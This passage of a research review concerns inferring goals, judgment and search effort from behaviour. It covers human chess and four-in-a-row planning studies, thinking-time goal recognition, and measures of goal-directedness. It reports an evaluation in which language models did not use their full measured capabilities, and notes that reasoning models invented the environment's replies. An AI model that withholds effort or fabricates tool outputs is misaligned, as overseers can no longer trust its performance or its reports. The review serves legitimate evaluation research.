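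The model was only slightly more accurate than the rival model. With players grouped by rating, the gain was 0.4 percentage points, or about 48 of the 12,040 test moves. A gain this small could be due to chance unless the two models were right and wrong on nearly the same moves. The gain appeared in all three groupings, but these used the same test moves, so they are not three independent results.

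Differences in competence could also explain the pattern in the budgets. Suppose the network finds a strong move 30% of the time without search and 60% of the time after examining 100 positions. One player judges positions no better than the network does, but searches hard and finds the move 60% of the time. Another finds it as often at a glance. The model can explain a higher success rate only by a larger budget, so it gives both players the same budget and counts the second player's competence as effort.

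Grouping players by their opponents' ratings doesn't avoid this, because strong players tend to meet strong opponents. Grouping by time limit is better, since people with more time probably search more. But different people may prefer different time limits, and Jacob and colleagues did not compare the same players across time limits.

An earlier paper provides some evidence on how much this matters. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used separate networks for players at different ratings. They added a search of 50 positions per move and measured how much better it predicted the players' moves:

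| Players' rating | Network alone | Best result with search | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 0.2 |
| 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 0.5 |
| 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 1.1 |

Search improved predictions more for stronger players even though each group had its own network, which suggests that stronger players do plan more. But search helped even more when a network predicted players rated above those it was trained on, because search partly made up for the network's judgment being too weak for those players.

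The same thing may have happened to a lesser degree when the ratings matched. The network for the strongest group played hundreds of rating points below the players it imitated, while the weakest networks, when they chose their most likely moves, seemed to play better than the players they imitated. The networks' shortfall therefore grew with the players' rating, as the gain from search did. Separate networks reduce the confusion between judgment and search, but these did not remove it.

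### A design that separates the two

A better experiment would observe the same players under several time limits. The model would need one value function per player, fixed across time limits, and a separate budget distribution for each player under each limit. Very quick moves would mainly reveal the player's judgment, because they leave little time for search, and slower moves would reveal what the player gained by searching. Researchers have also fitted judgment and search for individual players of a four-in-a-row game.

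Suppose one player finds 60% of the good moves in a second and 65% in a minute, while another finds 30% in a second and 65% in a minute. A model with one value function for both would infer the same search budget for them in slow games, where their results match. In fast games, it would have to attribute the first player's better results to a long search that nobody could do in a second. With a separate value function for each player, the model can attribute the first player's quick moves to better judgment.

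This design assumes that time pressure changes how much players search but not how well they judge a position. If it also makes their judgment worse, the model would overestimate how much their search decreased. To check this, the researchers could ask players to rate positions they had seen only briefly, with and without a clock running. They could also simulate players with known heuristics and budgets and test whether the fitting method recovers both.

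The problems have to be difficult enough to reveal a difference. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated agents in a version of Callaway and colleagues' clicking task with branching maps of different sizes. The agents planned one, two or three steps ahead and remembered either the last two or the last five rewards they had uncovered. An observer watched the clicks and tried to identify which of the six combinations it was dealing with:

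| Steps from start to end of the map | Agents identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 88% |

On the smallest map, the observer did no better than guessing. An agent that can plan three steps ahead gains nothing from planning the third step when the map ends after two. The agents were simulated and of a kind the observer knew, and memory is not the same as a heuristic. But the result shows that an observer can distinguish two limits on planning in one task but not at all in a smaller version of it.

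### Thinking times

If searching takes time, an agent's pauses are evidence of how much it searched. Four of the agents in the maze with the dead end take the same six steps from S to G, but they stop to search in different places:

| Heuristic | B | Cells examined at S | At R2 | At R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Straight-line | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Straight-line | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
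| Accurate | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

An observer with a stopwatch could tell the agent that pauses three times from one that pauses only at the start. The two agents with a budget of 10 are harder to tell apart. Both pause once, and unless the observer knows how long each agent takes to examine a cell, they can't tell whether it examined 7 cells or 10.

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Goal Recognition with Timing Information*, used pauses to infer goals. Their simulated agent searches before each move and tends to search longer when its two best options look equally good. If v₁ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal by the best action and v₂ the cost by the second-best, the length of the search depends on

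v₁ / (1.2 v₂ − v₁).

When both actions cost 10, this value is 5, and the agent thinks for a relatively long time. It drops to 1.25 when the second action costs 15, and the agent moves sooner. The observer simulates this agent for every possible goal and compares the simulated thinking times with the observed ones. The more they differ for a goal, the less likely that goal becomes. The observer combines this evidence with the evidence from the actions.

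Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on ten standard sets of goal-recognition problems, using only the first quarter of each agent's actions. The score depends on how highly the method ranks the true goal. Guessing scores 10, and lower is better:

| Evidence | Cost estimates from a short search | Costs from full plans |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 6.06 | 6.22 |
| Actions and simulated thinking times | 3.76 | 3.82 |
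| Actions and a cruder estimate of thinking times | 7.48 | 7.10 |

The standard problems don't include thinking times, so the team generated the times with the same simulated agent that the observer used. The large improvement in the second row is therefore close to a best case. Even then, the timing evidence made the results worse in the intrusion-detection problems. An observer using the cruder estimate, which applied the formula directly instead of simulating a search, did worse overall than one that ignored time. Using thinking times only to break ties was safer. With full plans, the crude estimate then scored 6.16, slightly better than actions alone.

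The team then asked 50 people to solve 24 puzzles in Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes a box to a target. The puzzles used six maps with four possible targets each. The first move was the same for every target on a map, so it gave no information about the goal. An observer that used only this move ranked the true goal at 2.5 out of 4 on average, the same as guessing. When it also used the time people took before the move, the average rank improved to 1.75. The analysis had one case for each puzzle, so it seems to have pooled the times of many people, and a single person's pause would be a noisier clue.

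People use such clues only slightly when they watch others. The same participants saw 13 pairs of Sokoban scenes in which a player took either half a second or three seconds over a move. They were more likely to choose the harder goal after the long pause, but they still preferred the easier one. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) reports a similar effect among 95 people. Their average confidence in an easy goal was 0.69 before the player moved, 0.86 after a move with a short pause, and 0.75 after the same move with a long one. Adding thinking times to the paper's model of these judgments did not improve its overall fit.

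The observers did not use all the information in the players' thinking times. In the 2024 study, players took 2.8 seconds on average to plan for an easy goal and 7.8 seconds for a hard one.

These studies used time to infer the goal, but an observer who knows the goal could use time to infer effort. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents a chess program that predicts how long a person would think about a position and sets its search budget in proportion. A researcher could likewise set each player's budget from the observed thinking time and attribute the remaining differences between players to competence.

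The length of a pause before a move is an imperfect measure of search. The player may have planned the move several turns earlier, know it by heart, or have paused for some other reason. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the thinking time for one move does not depend on earlier moves. This fits an agent that searches afresh every time, but not one that carries out a stored plan, as the 2020 agent does. An observer of the 2020 agent would have to attribute a quick move in the middle of a plan to an earlier search.

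### Time limits and matched problems

Observers learn more from a player's thinking time when something outside the player changes it. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained a network to predict people's moves from the position, the players' ratings and the clock. In positions where the player had less than 5% of the starting time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves. For the same positions, the network blundered on 11.4% of moves with the real clock readings and 9.0% with readings changed to show plenty of time. A similar network without clock data blundered on 9.5%.

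About four fifths of the network's blunders remained when the clock showed plenty of time. If people behaved the same way, extra time would prevent only a minority of the blunders they make in a rush, and the rest would point to either limited competence or effort that players withhold even when they have time. But Dziwniel and Lu caution that their results describe networks, not people. Nobody gave the players more time, and the network does no search, so it cannot show how a player's search changed.

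Many earlier chess models left out the moves that would help most in telling low competence from low effort. Jacob, Wu and colleagues, for example, excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This removes some careless play, but also the positions where a lack of search is most likely to affect the move chosen.

The observer can also change the problem without changing the value of any option. In the maze with the dead end, adding more misleading cells to the left branch leaves the best route at six steps. If the straight-line agent has enough budget to search them all, it pauses longer as the dead end grows, while the agent with the accurate heuristic pauses for the same time as before. The observer can then tell apart the two agents that each paused once, even without knowing how fast either searches.

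An observer can also see this difference in the agents' choices, without timing them. With a budget of 10, the straight-line agent goes right when the dead end has at most 8 cells and left when it is longer. The observer can therefore find the agent's budget by adding 2 to the length of the longest dead end it avoids. The agent with the accurate heuristic always goes right.

The budget estimate depends on knowing which cells mislead the agent. Suppose another agent also has a budget of 10, but its heuristic rules out half the cells in a dead-end area. It goes right until the area has more than 16 cells, so an observer who assumed it used straight-line distance would estimate its budget at 18. The observer could detect the mistake from the agent's pauses, which would grow only half as fast as expected as the dead end got larger.

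## What studies of human planners show

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether strong chess players judge positions better or search further ahead. According to Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Adriaan de Groot asked players in the 1940s to think aloud while choosing a move, and found no difference between stronger and weaker players. But the stronger players were better at rebuilding positions from memory. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test and included scrambled positions. Players rebuilt legal positions better than scrambled ones, which suggested that they remember positions as small familiar patterns. Other experiments pointed to search. When players had to count backwards while choosing a move, which should hinder search but not pattern recognition, experts suffered more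 than novices.

Nobody yet has a step-by-step model of how people plan in chess, so much of the recent evidence comes from a simpler game.

### A model of four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimated judgment and search separately for each player of four-in-a-row. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions.

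The model's heuristic counts patterns on the board: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row, and four in a row. Except for a completed four, a pattern counts only if there is still room to complete it. From the point of view of the player to move, the value of a position is

V = C Σ wᵢ nᵢ(own) − Σ wᵢ nᵢ(opponent) + centre term + noise,

where nᵢ is the number of patterns of type i and wᵢ is their weight. The centre term favours pieces near the middle of the board. The factor C is there because a three-in-a-row wins at once for the player to move, who can still block the opponent's.

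To choose a move, the model does the following:

1. With a small probability, it makes a random move and skips the remaining steps.
2. It overlooks some patterns. Each pattern at each place on the board drops out with probability δ, and stays out until the model has moved.
3. It follows the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and adds the possible next moves at the end of it.
4. It evaluates the new positions and discards any move that scores too far below the best one.
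5. It passes the values back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move.
6. It stops with a fixed probability, or as soon as the outcome is certain. Otherwise it returns to step 3.
7. It makes the move with the highest value.

For example, suppose Black has two candidate moves with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model evaluates White's replies to the first and finds one that lowers that move's value to 0.3. The second move now has the higher value, so the model explores it next.

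The model is a budgeted heuristic search. Its number of rounds follows the same kind of distribution as the budget of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent with r = 1, except that there is always at least one round. Unlike in that agent, the noise affects the estimates rather than the order of the search, and the model searches again before every move instead of carrying out a partial plan.

### Three measures and how well they hold up

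The model has ten adjustable settings, which the team fitted to each player's moves and then condensed into three measures:

- Planning depth is the number of moves, counting both sides, in the line of play that the model considers best when it stops. The team averaged it over 5,482 positions. It depends mainly on the probability of stopping.
- Heuristic quality is the correlation between the heuristic's values and the results of perfect play from the same positions.
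- Feature drop rate is δ, the probability of overlooking a pattern.

In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to. With ten pieces on the board, a random guess would be right 4% of the time. Thirty observers who watched short stretches of play could tell the model from people only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparisons with 22 alternative models showed that the model needed the pattern-based heuristic, the search and the overlooked patterns to predict people's choices.

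The team also tested the model against thinking times and eye movements. To predict how long each player would think, they added a rule that ends the search when the decision is unlikely to change, and used the resulting search trees. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with actual thinking times, so the model explains only about an eighth of the variation. In a separate experiment, an eye tracker recorded which squares ten players looked at, and these correlated at 0.54 with the squares the model visited in its search. Squares up to seven moves ahead in the model's best line helped predict where players looked, though the first few moves mattered most.

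### Practice and time limits

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, held no more than two days apart. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used for chess ratings. A player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to score about 63% against them. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that deeper planning added 36 points and overlooking fewer patterns added 46, while changes in heuristic quality subtracted about 7. These add up to 75 points, which is 15 short of the full gain but well within the uncertainty of 26 points in the total.

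Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, which changed at random from game to game. The team also analysed 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a mobile app. The table shows how much each measure changed along the fitted trend line:

| Comparison | Playing strength | Planning depth | Feature drop rate | Heuristic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 to session 5 | +86 | +1.0 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
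| 5-second to 20-second limit | −30 (not significant) | +0.6 | +0.04 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| First 20 to last 20 of 100 app games | +90 | +0.9 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

Longer time limits led people to plan more deeply but not to play better. According to the model, people also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit. It is not clear why they would overlook more.

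Heuristic quality improved among the app users but not among the laboratory players. The app users started lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.53, and after 100 games they had roughly reached the laboratory players' starting level. The laboratory players may have had little left to learn, since the game has only a few useful patterns and most are easy to guess from the rules. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect that experts in chess or Go also gain from knowing more patterns, so the small role of the heuristic in four-in-a-row may not hold in those games.

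### Deeper search in less time

Heuristic quality is a good measure of search competence because it directly measures the heuristic's accuracy. Planning depth measures search effort if effort means the number of positions a player examines. If effort means time spent, it fell in the later sessions, when players planned deeper but moved slightly faster.

Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice helps players take in important patterns more quickly, leaving time to examine more positions. They asked 19 trained players and 19 newcomers to rebuild positions after seeing them for ten seconds. In one position, 84% of the trained players correctly rebuilt a three-in-a-row, compared with 42% of the newcomers. If this explanation is right, the extra depth comes from skill at seeing patterns, even though it appears in the model as a longer search.

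Overlooked patterns are harder to classify. They reduce competence in that the same amount of search achieves less, but the player knows the pattern and could have found it with the effort of looking again. In several positions where a player missed something obvious, eye tracking showed that the player had mostly never looked at the relevant square. Lack of time does not seem to be the cause, since people overlooked more when the time limit was longer.

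Players may also use patterns that the model lacks, such as a shape that lets them make two threes in a row at once, when the opponent can block only one. A greater fitted planning depth might therefore reflect this knowledge, just as a larger fitted budget in Jacob and colleagues' model can reflect better judgment in chess.

Van Opheusden and colleagues reply that their fits do not confuse planning depth with the weights of patterns, at least for the patterns in the model. The link between playing strength and depth also held in all 22 versions of the model where they could test it, including one with extra three-piece patterns. They concede that patterns outside the model could matter, but have no evidence that adding more would change the result. The experiment with time limits is better evidence, because depth rose when players had more time and heuristic quality did not change significantly.

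The absolute depth estimates are less reliable than the differences between them. The model fits people best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. One reason is that the model stops at random and often keeps searching after its decision has settled. The rule that ends the search earlier gives lower depths, but they still increase with expertise. Noise in the model's estimates also adds up along each line of play, so its plans for later moves are only loose.

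### Planning from age 8 to 25

Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues, in *Distinct Developmental Trajectories In The Cognitive Components Of Complex Planning*, used the same game and model with 156 people aged 8 to 25, who each played 35 games online. Heuristic quality improved mostly between childhood and early adolescence, while planning depth increased steadily up to adulthood. The feature drop rate did not change with age. The measures that predicted playing strength also differed between age groups:

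| Age | Heuristic quality | Planning depth | Feature drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 | Yes | No | No |
| 13–17 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 18–25 | No | Yes | Yes |

Children who judged positions well played better than other children, while adults who planned more deeply played better than other adults. Scores on a reasoning test explained only part of the improvement with age in judgment and planning depth. On average, 89% of the positions players faced were new to them, so they could rarely have relied on remembering good moves.

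Older participants also took longer over their moves, so they may have planned deeper partly because they put in more effort. The adults in the practice experiment, by contrast, planned deeper in less time. Ma and colleagues compared different people at each age, so the results do not show that any individual child develops in this order.

### People playing a game for the first time

In a rival model, beginners hardly search. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 302 people play unfamiliar board games against each other, one round of each game. Their model searches one move ahead and scores each move by how much it advances the player's goal and blocks the opponent's. They compared it with an "expert" model, adapted from van Opheusden and colleagues, that searches about five moves ahead.

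The one-move model gave people's actual moves about 1.7 times as much probability as the expert model did, and about twice as much as random choice. It described play best in 37 of 41 games. Late in a game, models that looked further ahead predicted moves about as well, perhaps because fewer moves were left to consider.

The expert model also had a more elaborate heuristic, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of search depth. In an experiment that comes closer, Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to judge, from the rules alone, how likely the first player was to win. When the team changed only the model's lookahead, versions that searched deeper matched these judgments less well.

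Players in van Opheusden and colleagues' study already had an estimated depth of about five moves in their first session. People probably search more as they get to know a game, but a rise from one move to five within half an hour seems too large for learning alone to explain. Part of the gap probably comes from the models, since random stopping inflates the estimated depth.

Researchers always have to infer a person's search tree. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead studied 14 language models, including DeepSeek-R1, that write out their reasoning before each move in four-in-a-row. The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1 to 3.5 moves, less than the estimates for people, and stronger models considered more candidate moves rather than looking further ahead. Chen and colleagues warn that the human and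 language-model depths are not strictly comparable, because the human depths come from a fitted model and the language models' depths come from written text.

A formula based only on the position right after each candidate move predicted the language models' choices better than one that used the whole search tree. Van Opheusden and colleagues found the opposite for people. Chen and colleagues then deleted parts of the reasoning in three of the models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences were put back, the choice changed in fewer than 5% of cases, and restoring the deeper analysis lowered that share by at most another 2 percentage points. Counting the positions a player examines can therefore overstate how much of the search affects the decision.

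### Thinking time in chess

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues examined how people divide their time between chess positions where more thought helps and those where it doesn't, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (2025). They estimated the value of computation by comparing the moves that the chess engine Stockfish chose after looking one move ahead and 15 moves ahead. They chose two positions that came up often in online games. In one, both searches led to the same move, so more thought had no value. In the other, the deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by 0.15.

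The team collected over 12,000 moves from each position, in games where each player started with between one and 15 minutes on the clock. Players thought longer in the slower games, and the increase was much steeper in the position that rewarded thought. Their moves also improved with more time in that position, up to a point, but not in the other. The results were much the same when the team looked at the time left on the clock instead of the starting time.

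In the position that rewarded thought, weaker players chose much better moves in slow games than in fast ones. Stronger players took less time and already chose good moves in the fastest games, so they gained less. This suggests that strong players owe much to quick judgment, and that weaker players can partly make up for weaker judgment by searching longer. But strong players had little room to improve in this position and might have gained more in a harder one. The experiments in which players counted backwards suggest instead that experts depend more on search than novices do, since their play suffered more when they could not search properly.

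Two positions are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and because players choose their own time limits, players in slow games may differ from players in fast ones. An earlier study, described in the 2026 review by Kuperwajs and colleagues, covered far more positions, drawn from 12.5 million games. It also found that players thought longer where planning was more valuable, and that the effect was greater in stronger players. Skilled players therefore seem better at deciding where to put their effort.

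More time improved people's moves in chess but not their results in four-in-a-row. Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest that online chess players badly want to win and so stay attentive when they have more time. Alternatively, time pressure may affect the quality of single moves more than it affects ratings. The researchers leave the question open and propose checking how often chess players blunder in known positions.

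Other tasks in the 2026 review show how people limit their search. In one, participants moved through a network of gains and losses where the best route sometimes began with a large loss. They considered several branches but abandoned the unpromising ones, much as the four-in-a-row model discards moves with low values. In another, participants traced a path through disks that scrolled down a touchscreen, earning more for larger disks. They planned several steps ahead and tended to save effort by planning fewer steps ahead or replanning less often, rather than by calculating less precisely.

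## Failing at a goal and not pursuing it

In the maze with the dead end, the agent with the straight-line heuristic and a budget of 2 moves back and forth between L2 and L3 forever, even though it chooses every move by searching for G. The budgeted search model suggests that we count an agent as pursuing a goal if a planner with that goal, and some plausible heuristic and budget, would behave as the agent does. An observer who judged only by success would instead conclude that this agent had no interest in G.

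### Focus

Zhi-Xuan's comment on competence and effort was a reply to Adam Shimi's post *Focus* (2020), which made a similar argument. Shimi used the example of the Go program AlphaGo. We can predict much of what AlphaGo does by assuming that it is trying to win, and it usually does win. It would consistently lose to the stronger AlphaZero, but it would still be trying. Shimi concluded that a weak player can be as goal-directed as a strong one, although someone may play so badly that it becomes debatable whether they are trying at all.

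Shimi proposed measuring how far a system is trying to achieve a goal, and called this its focus. The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe the goal as a set of states, and give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error, could produce for this reward. Include the poor policies from early in training.
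3. Choose a measure of the distance between two policies. If the policies involve no chance, this can be the number of states in which they take different actions.
4. Measure the distance from the system's policy to this collection. The shorter the distance, the higher the focus.

AlphaGo would have a high focus on winning however often it lost, because training for that goal could produce its policy.

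The second step causes trouble because training has to start from some policy. If no training is required, every policy is in the collection and every system is maximally focused on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the value of every state at least once. Joe Collman replied that a Go player who had visited every position would be extremely capable, so this condition would make focus depend on competence again. The condition would also be too easy to meet for a learner that updates many positions at once. Shimi dropped the condition but had no replacement.

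Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the policies in the collection would generalize badly, and he considered generalization a key feature of goal-directedness. Shimi had mentioned SARSA, a learning method that in its simplest form stores a separate value for each action in each state, so experience in one state does not change the values for any other.

More training would not solve this problem. Suppose someone who wants to eat sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A learner that had already updated every state would know about the fruit and avoid it, so trying it would count against the person's focus on sweet things, even though they tried it only because they had no way to know it was bitter. Shimi accepted the example but added that focus could still be high if such mistakes were rare.

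Michele Campolo described two agents with different goals and almost the same policy. Each agent moves along a row of 1,000 states, and can always either move on to the next state or return to the start. One agent gets its reward in state 500 and the other in state 501. Their best policies differ only in state 500, where the first agent returns to the start and the second moves on. The policies agree in 99.9% of states, so each agent is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal. Shimi thought behaviour might not distinguish such goals.

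Counting states gives the one decisive state no more weight than any of the other 999. Alex Flint doubted that any distance between policies would match how similar their behaviour is, since changing one sign in a neural network can turn purposeful behaviour into chaos. Shimi replied that focus compares what policies do, not how they work inside. This reply answers Flint's objection but not Campolo's, since Campolo's agents behave in nearly the same way.

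Broad goals are also too easy to satisfy. Every policy is optimal for the goal of being in any state at all, so every system is maximally focused on it. In Collman's example, a robot that only fetches bananas would count as fully focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". Collman suggested testing a system in many environments, including one with no bananas and a chess position one move from checkmate, and using its worst result. Shimi liked the idea but still wanted to give less weight to goals that many states satisfy.

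### What a budgeted planner changes

A planner works out its actions from a model of the world, so it can act sensibly in states it has never visited. This gives it the generalization that Shah found missing. An observer can also compare how probable the agent's actions are under each goal, and so no longer needs a distance between policies. In Campolo's example, the agent would make the same moves under either goal until it reaches state 500, and its next move shows which goal it has.

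Broad goals lose much of their advantage too. A planner whose goal is already satisfied has an empty plan, so an agent whose goal is to be in any state at all would stay where it is. If the agent takes even one step, that is evidence against this goal. Similarly, a planner whose goal was to get either bananas or a chess win would pursue whichever looked easier, so a robot that ignores an easy win to fetch distant bananas probably wants only bananas.

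The minimum budget remains a problem because an agent with a budget of 1 never moves, whatever its goal. A stone therefore behaves like a planner with a budget of 1 and any goal.

The heuristic also gives the observer too much freedom. The observer can explain almost any route as an attempt to reach G by assuming a heuristic that falls steadily along that route, which an agent with a budget of 2 would then follow. Shah had raised the same difficulty about reinforcement learning, where a contrived learning method could output a fixed policy whenever it received a particular goal. The observer has to limit the possible heuristics in advance because behaviour alone cannot limit them.

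The 2020 model still can't explain the bitter fruit, because its agent always has the true map. To explain such a mistake, the observer also has to infer the agent's beliefs, as Reddy and colleagues did.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, took up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing:

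MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over its behaviour. P_β is a Boltzmann policy for the goal whose values assume that later choices are equally noisy.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best β gives that move a probability of 80% and the other move 20%. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes the other way also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

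MacDermott and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming that only optimal agents have goals. Varying β allows for every level of performance, but it represents poor performance as randomness. In a small grid with a cliff along one side, they tested policies that took a random action with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. MEG fell toward zero as the policies got worse.

For an agent that fails systematically, the result can be misleading. In its endless loop, the agent with a budget of 2 has a real choice only at L2, where it can turn back toward S, which is the way to G, or go on to L3. It always goes on to L3. As in Jacob and colleagues' two mazes, no positive β can make the worse move more likely than the better one, so any score above zero would have to come from a negative β, as if the agent were avoiding G. A budgeted planner with the goal G predicts every move correctly.

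MEG also depends on how hard the goal is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in the grid, the optimal policy's score for the true goal fell, because reaching the target had become weaker evidence of trying to reach it. MEG can also give very different scores to nearly identical policies, whereas focus gives Campolo's two agents nearly the same score. Two policies that differ only in what they do in the starting state may lead to different parts of the environment, and only the states a system visits count toward its score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of evidence, and warn that a low score does not show that a system has no goal.

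Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures confuse aiming at a goal with being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the maze, nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any, so a mouse searching for cheese scores zero, the same as one wandering aimlessly. Modeling the mouse as a planner that wrongly believes there is cheese could distinguish the two cases, since the model would predict an orderly search.

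Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specifically an observer should describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Modeling the agent as a budgeted planner does not settle which description is right either, because two descriptions of a goal lead to the same predictions until the agent meets a situation where they conflict.

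### Dividing by capability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with the confusion between aim and ability by measuring ability separately. Their team included Rohin Shah. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

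R is the agent's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the best average result possible with the agent's measured capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its capabilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve stacking blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one of the paper's examples, the blocks are 8.86, 8.17 and 5.10 cm high, and the model has to build two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. The best solution is to leave the tallest block on its own. The lower tower is then 8.86 cm high, compared with 8.17 or 5.10 cm for the other two ways of dividing the blocks, so random choice averages 7.38 cm. Suppose a model averages 8.3 cm, and separate tests of its abilities predict 8.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is then

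(8.3 − 7.38) / (8.6 − 7.38) = 0.75.

Dividing by the gain from a perfect solution instead would give 0.62, but part of that shortfall would be due to limited ability.

Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks:

| Task | What the model does | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measures the blocks and builds the highest tower it can from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
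| Cognitive Effort | Receives the heights and names the best way to divide the blocks into two towers | Listing, evaluating and choosing divisions |
| Plan and Execute | Does the same and also builds the towers, despite random disruptions | The above, and building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Does all of this, but has to measure the blocks first | All of the above |

To find R_c for Information Gathering, the team first asked each model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding errors of this size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the resulting towers is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully in the larger task as it did in the separate test.

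Careful measurement takes effort because each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With one reading of each block, a model would judge an 8 cm block to be taller than an 8.5 cm block about a third of the time. With ten readings of each, it would make this mistake about 9% of the time.

The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and continued without taking more.

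Goal-directedness also differed from performance. No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a given pair of towers but no better than the others at the whole task. The models' ranking was roughly the same across the four tasks and, except for the Gemini models, similar in a test of whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell.

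Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, but they remained well below what its abilities would allow. The team also checked whether the models did worse simply because larger tasks involve more text. The Gemini models generally did better when the team led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when it set the whole task at once, so the length of the text was not the full explanation.

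These models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The best models already score close to 1, so detecting differences between newer models would require harder tasks.

### Effort or something wider

The number of measurements is close to search effort as the budgeted model defines it. Each measurement uses a step and improves the decision, much like the clicks in Callaway and colleagues' planning task. A model that takes five measurements in one setting and one in another has put less effort into the second. But GD is a ratio of results, which depend on more than effort.

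An agent that searches very little can still score 1 on goal-directedness (GD). If it makes as little effort in the separate ability tests as in the main task, the tests underestimate its ability and the ratio shows no shortfall. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, so GD mainly detects effort that drops as the task gets larger.

An agent can also score low without searching any less. With a budget of 10, the straight-line agent avoids a dead end of up to 8 cells but walks into a longer one. It searches equally hard in both mazes, but an observer who measured its ability in the small maze would expect it to succeed in the large one. Combining subtasks can similarly require an ability that none of the subtasks tests. Everitt and colleagues say their method assumes that it doesn't. In their logs, the models nearly always had the right general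 approach, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

Newer studies suggest that combining skills is often difficult in itself. *STaD* (2026) broke the problems in three benchmarks into steps and found that some models could do each step separately but failed when they had to apply the same knowledge in context. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, also concludes that agents that can do the parts of a task do not reliably succeed at the whole task.

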